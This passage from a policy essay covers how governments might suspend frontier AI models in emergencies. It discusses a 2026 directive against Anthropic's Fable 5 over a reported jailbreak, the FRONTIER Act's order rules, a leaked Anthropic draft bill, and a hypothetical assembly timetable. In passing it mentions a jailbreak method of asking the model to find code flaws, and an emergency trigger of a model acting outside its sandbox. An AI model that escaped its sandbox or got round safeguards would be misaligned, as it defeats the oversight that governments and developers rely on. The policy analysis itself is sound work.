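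Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the statement, officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic answered that other public models could find the same flaws. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the directive was justified, because no published rule defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant one. An executive order from the same month provided only for developers to submit models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

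The two sides settled the matter in private. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks. Nobody asked the public about this score, which may end up defining what counts as an emergency for the whole industry.

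The Institute for Law & AI describes the June order as a de facto licensing regime and thinks Congress urgently needs to pass a law. Anthropic asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, having just lost its main product for an unknown period. Everyone else has an interest in it too, because a government that doesn't have to state a rule when it acts can also decline to act without explaining why.

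### Powers that run out

On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on emergencies. Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against a dangerous system. The other, the FRONTIER Act, would give that power to the Commerce Department and has better rules on timing.

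Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how those rules would work. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress receives a copy. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.

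Expiry dates protect well against an order that nobody gets round to lifting, but less well against an official who keeps finding new reasons to renew it. A provisional order, a final order and two renewals together last 315 days, longer than an assembly needs from recruitment to reply. The summary also doesn't mention any public notice of each order. Both gaps are easy to fix. A second renewal could require a different body's agreement, and the department could announce that an order exists and when it ends without describing the danger.

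### A bill drafted in private

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared this proposal to aviation regulation and contrasted it with an OpenAI plan under which the evaluator couldn't block anything.

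Meanwhile the company was showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws.

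Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did find the draft better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape and automated AI research.

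Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is partly fair, since the company had published its general policy. But the June framework listed evaluator licensing among the functions that federal law would take over, and the draft bill contained no licensing. Readers could see this difference only because somebody leaked the text.

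The episode went from closed to open, but the opening was an accident. Interest groups often give lawmakers private drafts, and the public normally first reads a bill when a member introduces it, after its sponsors have committed to its main choices. FRONTIER's sponsors also started with a private draft, but they published it in June and asked for comments before introducing the bill in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The reports on Anthropic's draft mention no similar plan.

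The text of a bill meets none of the tests for secrecy. The need for candour could justify hiding who argued for which clause, but not the clauses themselves once a legislator has them. Open criticism also worked quickly. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The June order probably shaped the draft. Hashim thinks the company wrote the bill to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. If so, an emergency nobody had planned for led a developer to propose making it harder to act in later emergencies. A public mandate in place before June might have spared both sides this, though a government that wanted to ignore the mandate could probably have found another legal route.

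### One timetable from start to review

In a hypothetical country, a regulator wants a mandate for three frontier developers, each of which releases a new model every 16 weeks. The regulator uses the fifteen-member closed group described earlier, in which five members work for developers.

| Weeks | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Organiser, pollster, evaluators | Draw 100 members by lot; ask 2,000 people the questions on the ballot; publish a plain list of known dangers, including the ones they left out |
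| 9–18 | 100 members, three weekends | Hear developers, critics and utility managers; add dangers to the list; vote on the line and the emergency limits |
| 19–24 | Regulator | Answers each recommendation and publishes the mandate |
| 25–28 | Closed group | Decides two invented cases, and sends unclear wording back to the regulator in public |
| 29–80 | Closed group | Takes up to three weeks per case and publishes a notice every month |
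| 67–78 | 50 reviewers, two weekends | Read the notices, question the evaluators and advise on changes; the regulator replies by week 78 |
| 80 | Regulator | Renews or changes the mandate, or lets it lapse |

Half of the 50 reviewers come from the first assembly, so that some of them remember why it chose its line. The other half are new, because the original members may feel bound to defend that choice. The organiser picks all 50 by the end of week 28 and keeps them in reserve.

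Taking twenty-four weeks from recruitment to mandate could fit the schedule in the FRONTIER bill, which gives a new Commerce official 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Twenty-four weeks is 168 days, which leaves 12 to spare if recruitment starts on the first day. Under the bill, evaluators would also check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an assembly could tell them how to weigh the two.

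The emergency rule applies when an evaluator or the developer reports that a model has acted outside its sandbox without permission or that someone is using a model to attack an essential service. Three members of the closed group, two specialists and one person from an exposed service, decide within 24 hours. Two votes are enough to suspend the model for 14 days, and the regulator announces the suspension within 72 hours. The full group can extend the suspension once, by 45 days. An extension takes eight votes, because the usual ten would let the five developers block it by winning over one other member.

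An extension also reopens the mandate, so the 50 reserves meet on two weekends during those 45 days and advise on whether the limits still make sense. The suspension ends on day 59 unless the regulator has read their advice and made a new finding. Without reserves, the organiser would have to start eight weeks of recruitment on day 14, and the members would first meet on day 70, eleven days after the suspension had lapsed.

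**Other reasons to reopen.** Four members of the closed group, or the independent reader who checks its notices, can call in the reserves if a new kind of danger appears, or if a model scores more than twice as high on a listed test as any model the assembly heard about. The jump from two networks to eleven in the water case would qualify. The five developers could also call a review in the hope of loosening the line, so the old line stays in force until the regulator changes it.

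The mandate could lapse because the regulator misses its deadline. If the closed group may then approve releases as before, developers gain from the delay. If it may approve nothing, a hostile regulator can stop every release by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to let the group keep approving only models that do no better on the listed tests than ones it has already approved.

### Where the timetable breaks

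If developers released a new model every eight weeks instead of every sixteen, the assembly's part of the timetable would still work, though not comfortably. Members last hear evidence in week 18 and the mandate runs to week 80, so by the end that evidence is 62 weeks old. It would then be nearly eight models out of date for each developer, compared with nearly four at the sixteen-week pace. The reserves can make up for some of this.

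The closed group is what breaks. At the slower pace, three developers bring it about ten cases a year, which take 30 weeks. At the faster pace they bring nearly twenty, which take more than 58 weeks, and a year has only 52. The queue grows by more than six weeks every year. The group falls behind whenever

number of developers × weeks per case > weeks between one developer's models.

With three developers and three weeks per case, the group falls behind once the gap between each developer's models drops below nine weeks. With six developers, the threshold is eighteen weeks, so the group would be too slow even at the original pace.

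A group with a growing queue will probably start skipping work. It may shorten its reviews, let developers decide which models are minor, or leave the work to a few members. Each of these moves decisions back towards the companies, even if no one proposed that. A second group of fifteen would double the capacity, but the two groups could start to differ in how strictly they read the mandate, so the regulator should occasionally give both the same case and publish any difference. Cutting the review from three weeks to one would also clear the queue, but an evaluator would hardly have time to repeat a developer's tests.

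### Failures, early signs and remedies

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The public arrives after the choice | Officials have drafted the options before anyone recruits members | Publish the options they dropped, and let members restore them |
| Parallel processes miss each other | Their calendars share no date | Fix a date for exchanging results, and delay both if either slips |
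| An emergency comes before the mandate | Officials can't name the rule they would apply tomorrow | Adopt short interim limits with an expiry date while the assembly meets |
| The mandate goes stale | Members' briefings describe models that developers have already replaced | Set an end date, and let people outside the majority call a review |
| An emergency becomes permanent | An official renews an order with the same reasons as before | Require a fresh finding, and another body's agreement to a second renewal |
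| The closed group applies the mandate out of sight | A monthly notice is late, or a case number is missing | Give the independent reader the right to publish the gap |
| The group can't keep up | Waiting times rise for three months, and someone suggests exempting minor models | Add a second group, and publish the length of the queue |
| One interested party drafts the rules | Legislators discuss a text that outsiders can't quote | Publish it when the first legislator receives it, with changes from any earlier public version |
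| Reviews never end | The same party asks for each one | Keep the old line in force meanwhile, and cap the number each year |
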